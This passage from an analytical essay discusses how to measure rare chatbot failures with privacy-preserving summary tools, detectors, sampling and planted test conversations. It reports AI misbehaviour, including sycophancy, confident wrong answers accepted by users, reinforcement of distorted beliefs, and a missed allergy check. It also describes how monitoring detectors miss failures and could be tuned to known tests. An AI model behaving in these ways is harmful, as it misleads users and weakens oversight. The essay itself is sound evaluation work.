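For the chatbot with 375 failures and a 1% false-alarm rate, this is (1.13% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.15%, which is correct. But if the company had measured the false-alarm rate as 1.1%, the formula would have given fewer than 100 failures. Measuring that rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would require labelling about 38,000 conversations by hand. For a rare failure, reading 200 flagged conversations takes much less work and exposes far fewer people.

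Reading the flagged conversations does not reveal the 37 failures the detector missed. They are scattered among about 247,000 unflagged conversations, and a random sample of 500 would probably contain none. Dobi and colleagues' sampling method would help, because it selects items more often if a second model scores them as risky, then weights the results to correct for this. If readers check one in ten of the unflagged conversations that the second model scores as slightly risky, each failure they find counts as ten. The estimate would be rough, but it could show whether the detector misses a tenth of failures or half. The remaining unflagged conversations should keep a small chance of selection, in case both models miss the same kind of failure.

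Human readers make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that errors in human labels carry over into any figure based on those labels. The clinicians OpenAI consulted often disagreed about whether a reply was acceptable, so checking by hand requires more than one reader per conversation. Pinterest has three people label each item in its checks and uses the majority label.

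### Problems that the questions create

In its guidance for pilot partners, Anthropic warns that its tool can give misleading results. If a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will give one even when the conversation contains no evidence for it. In Anthropic's example, a researcher asks about each user's attitude to running, and Claude might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running because they seem to prefer sitting still. Similarly, a researcher who asks what Claude did wrong will get a fault for every conversation, including the good ones. Anthropic recommends offering an answer such as "nothing notable" or filtering for relevant conversations first, though the filter will also let through some irrelevant ones.

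The tool also tends to make problems sound worse than they are. A model names each group of conversations, and Anthropic instructs it to slightly prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This helps staff notice real harm, but the model may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". The names also tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in a group. These errors work against the company, because a researcher who took the names literally would overstate how dangerous Claude is.

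Anthropic found that testing the questions on WildChat caught only some of these problems, and it had to withhold one set of Oxford's results. The tests were also far too small to catch rare failures. Shao and colleagues refined each question on ten conversations, which would almost certainly include no example of a failure that occurs in 0.15% of conversations. Even 10,000 conversations would include only about 15.

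Group sizes are less reliable than they look. Anthropic says that running the tool twice on the same conversations produces different groups, so an apparent increase in a group's size since the last study may not be real. The tool also puts each conversation in only one group, although about 10% cover several topics. If the woman in the warfarin example had asked her question at the end of a long chat about a holiday, the tool might have counted the conversation as travel planning. When Anthropic checked by hand, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description. In a sample of 250,000, that would be about 7,500 conversations, or about 20 times the number of failures in the example. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to count with multiple-choice questions and to use the groups only to understand what each answer covers.

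### Failures too small to appear

If the minimum group size is 50 conversations and the sample is 250,000, a failure must occur in at least one in 5,000 conversations to form its own group. *Who's in Charge?* describes a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At that scale, a failure could happen nearly 20,000 times a day and never appear in the results. Even the 375 failures in the example could be missing from the results if Claude described them in so many ways that the tool split them into ten small groups.

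Researchers could see failures that are ten times rarer if they had ten times as many conversations and the minimum stayed the same. Analysing 2.5 million conversations would cost only about $1,200 at the rates Tamkin and colleagues reported in 2024. But Anthropic plans to raise its minimums to protect privacy, which would cancel some of the gain.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool is not useful for finding rare patterns and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. When Anthropic uses it to look for misuse, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and it can trace the results to individual accounts. A few authorised employees can then read flagged conversations. Anthropic evidently considers the protected summaries insufficient for its own safety work. Outsiders looking for equally rare failures would probably also need more than the summaries, though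 this doesn't entitle them to the same access as Anthropic.

### Comparing versions and following people

When researchers compare two versions of a chatbot, a detector's errors cancel out only if it makes the same errors on both, and even then false alarms can hide most of an improvement. Suppose a new version halves the number of dangerous replies from 375 to about 188. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the number of flags would fall by only 6%, from 2,834 to 2,667. If the new version also wrote more emotionally, and this raised the false-alarm rate to 1.1%, the number of flags would rise to about 2,917, and the chatbot would seem more dangerous even though it gave half as many dangerous replies.

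The people using the chatbot can change as well. *Who's in Charge?* also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that signs of distorted beliefs and dependence became more common. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models. But users might have become more willing to discuss their problems, or they might have stopped rating conversations about simple errors as the models improved, which would raise the share of troubling ones. Researchers could separate some of these explanations by sending the same test messages to both models.

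Counts from separate random samples can't show how one person changes. Suppose someone talks to a chatbot every evening for two months, and each conversation has a 1 in 400 chance of entering the sample. The sample has only about a 1% chance of including two or more of those 60 conversations, and even then the tool would not link them.

Shao and colleagues faced a small version of this problem. They found that users restarted the conversation in only 0.8% of cases where something had gone wrong, but the study could count only restarts within the same chat. It would have missed anyone who gave up and opened a new chat.

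Researchers don't necessarily need transcripts to study change over time. OpenAI's study with MIT used labels linked to accounts to follow about 6,000 people. A company could also link the labels itself and publish, for example, the share of users whose chatbot more often supported a belief about being followed in their fourth week than in their first. Researchers would still have to know in advance which change to look for.

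### Failures nobody has named

The best argument for reading transcripts is that somebody has to describe a failure before a model can count it. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) first read WildChat conversations, guided by rough labels from a model, and identified eight kinds of failure, such as a confident wrong answer that the user accepts, or a plausible reply to a question the user didn't mean to ask. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 look for these in 100,000 conversations. It found some kind of failure in 63%, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong.

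That 79% is probably too high. In the most common kind of failure, the user left abruptly, but people also leave when they have what they need, and 63% of the conversations were a single question and answer. In longer conversations, the share of failures with no sign from the user fell to 50%, which still makes complaints and thumbs-down clicks a poor way to find failures. When Potts and Sudhof put 2,000 of the old questions to newer models, the models failed much less often, but users would still have had trouble noticing most of the failures.

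A count can also be zero because the failure has no category. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) tested a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 scripted conversations, the automated check reported no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the model that scored them wrote 114 notes about problems with the customer's basket or with confirming the order. But it could give scores only for understanding the customer, personalisation and "brand voice", and it filed 113 of the notes under brand voice. The software that decided whether a conversation had failed did not use the scores.

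In one of the scripts, a customer mentions a dairy allergy just before confirming an order. A safe chatbot would check the basket for milk, but the scoring model had no category for safety, so it counted zero failures of this kind. No statistical correction can recover the true number from a count of zero, but anyone who read the conversation would have understood the danger.

Summaries can still turn up things nobody was looking for. Tamkin and colleagues describe a network of accounts that used Claude to produce search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, so a person reading them one at a time might have missed the pattern. Their tool also revealed that Anthropic's safety software was flagging the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. In *Who's in Charge?*, one label was meant for users who treated the AI as their master, but a description showed that the model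 had also applied it to users who made the AI call them master.

These discoveries were all patterns that many conversations shared and a short description could capture. A summary is less likely to reveal something like the ritual message in the Stanford study, which one person pasted into conversation after conversation. Researchers looking for unknown failures should use summaries to decide which conversations to read, not as a substitute for reading them.

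### Where counts are enough

The company's case is much stronger for common patterns. Suppose half of all conversations contain a misunderstanding, and a researcher uses the detector whose flags were correct only 12% of the time for dangerous replies. If it still catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, 99% of its flags will be correct. It will flag 45.5% of conversations, which is close enough to the true 50% for most purposes.

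In Shao and colleagues' results on "friction", users who challenged the model's reasoning after something went wrong reached a productive outcome 81.5% of the time, while those who removed an image and tried again had an unproductive outcome in 40.4% of cases. Claude judged which outcomes were productive, so these figures may be off by several points. A company could still reasonably decide from them to improve how its chatbot handles images, and it would gain little by letting strangers read the conversations.

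Researchers can also narrow the sample so that a rare failure makes up a larger share of it. In the pharmacist's example, fewer than 1% of conversations included advice about painkillers, but in half of those, Claude failed to ask about other medicines. If she studied only conversations about painkillers, false alarms from other subjects would no longer matter. She would still have to check how many painkiller conversations the filter had missed.

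### Ways to check counts without opening the logs

A random sample of 500 conversations would be enough to check simple labels, but trusted outsiders who read it would probably find at most one dangerous reply. In the example with 375 failures, they might instead read 200 flagged conversations and 1,000 unflagged ones, with the unflagged ones chosen mostly from those a second model rated suspicious. Reading these 1,200 conversations would expose fewer than 0.5% of those in the study. Someone other than the company should choose the conversations, and the readers should describe in general terms any failure that the researchers' questions did not cover.

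For a similar check, people who donate their Claude histories to researchers could also agree to let Anthropic run its questions on the same conversations. The researchers could then read the text to see which labels were wrong and why. Histories from people who came to harm would be especially useful, because they contain many examples of failures that are rare elsewhere. If researchers confirmed 100 dangerous replies and the company's model had flagged 90 of them, they could estimate that it catches between 84% and 96% of such replies. But donors' conversations differ from other people's, so the results would be a poor guide to how many false alarms to expect in ordinary use.

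Researchers could test a detector without exposing any users by planting invented conversations, much as airports test security staff by sending fake weapons through the scanners. They might write 100 conversations in which the chatbot gives dangerous replies and 100 that only look dangerous, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a novelist's murder scene. An independent organisation would mix them into the sample, record how the detector labelled them, and remove them before the tool grouped the conversations. The company should not know which conversations were tests, or it could tune its detector to them.

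Invented conversations are probably easier to classify than real ones, in which people hint, joke and change the subject. They can also reveal only failures that somebody has already thought of. A company that wanted to rely on its counts would therefore need some people to read real conversations. It could ask users for permission when they open an account, which would be kinder than contacting them after software has flagged them as suicidal. However, the check would then leave out anyone who declined.
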